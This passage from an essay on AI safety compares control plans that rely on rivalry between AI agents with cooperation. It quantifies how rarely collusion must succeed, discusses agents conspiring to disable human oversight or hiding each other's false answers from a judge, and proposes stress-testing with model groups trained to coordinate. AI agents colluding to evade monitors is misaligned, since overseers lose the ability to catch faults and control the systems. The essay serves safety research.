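The two kinds of plan also need very different success rates. A rivalry plan meant to prevent a catastrophe can fail because of a single successful conspiracy. Cooperation is useful only if it works most of the time, and sometimes it has to work every time. Suppose agents have 50 independent opportunities to coordinate:

| Chance of success each time | At least one success in 50 | Success all 50 times |
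|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1% | Practically never |
| 10% | 99.5% | Practically never |
| 90% | Practically certain | 0.5% |
| 99% | Practically certain | 61% |
| 99.98% | Practically certain | 99% |

If coordination fails nine times out of ten, at least one of 50 attempted conspiracies will almost certainly succeed, while the fleets will overfish in about 45 years out of 50. A moderate obstacle therefore serves neither plan. To keep the risk of any successful conspiracy down to 1%, each attempt must have only about a 0.02% chance of success. For the fleets, a 90% success rate might be enough, since a lake can recover from an occasional bad year. But two armed rivals whose agents must avoid war in 50 crises need a success rate of about 99.98% per crisis to keep the overall risk of war down to 1%.

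The comparison assumes that failed conspirators can try again. Suppose instead that people catch 20% of failed attempts and shut the whole group down when they do. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the conspirators eventually succeed 36% of the time. If people catch 80% of failures, that falls to 12%. Better detection lowers the risk without making approved cooperation harder, so it is probably a better use of effort than making coordination slightly harder for everyone.

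The comparison also assumes that one case of successful coordination is a disaster. This may be true of a plot to disable human oversight, but not of a month of high prices. Customers benefit if collusion becomes half as common, so an obstacle that only sometimes works is still useful in a market. Pricing experiments may therefore make plans that rely on rivalry look safer than they are when the stakes are much higher.

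This difference explains part of the dispute between Drexler and his critics. To refute the claim that AI systems will inevitably collude, Drexler needs only one arrangement in which they don't. But a developer who uses an arrangement to control dangerous systems has to show that the systems have no way around it, and Christiano's cookie thieves keep finding new ways. Drexler can be right that collusion is avoidable even if nobody has yet built a system that people should rely on.

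### What each plan should stop assuming

Developers who rely on rivalry should not assume that agents will stay bad at coordinating, or that they pursue only the reward for winning. They can test a plan on agents that coordinate unusually well. The forum essay *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* proposes training groups of models for this purpose, to find out which safeguards work in the worst case. If such a group tries hard to hide a fault and a separate reviewer still finds it, the plan doesn't depend on the agents being bad at coordinating or well-meaning. The July 2026 incident was a much easier test because, according to the essay, very simple measures would have stopped those agents.

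Researchers in cooperative AI should stop treating harm to outsiders as a secondary effect that usually resolves without intervention. When they publish a method that helps agents cooperate, they could also report how it affects customers in a pricing game and the judge in a debate. Suppose agents expose a partner's false answer 95% of the time before learning the method and 70% of the time afterwards. The method may still be worth using for fishing agreements, but a developer would know not to train debaters or code reviewers with it.
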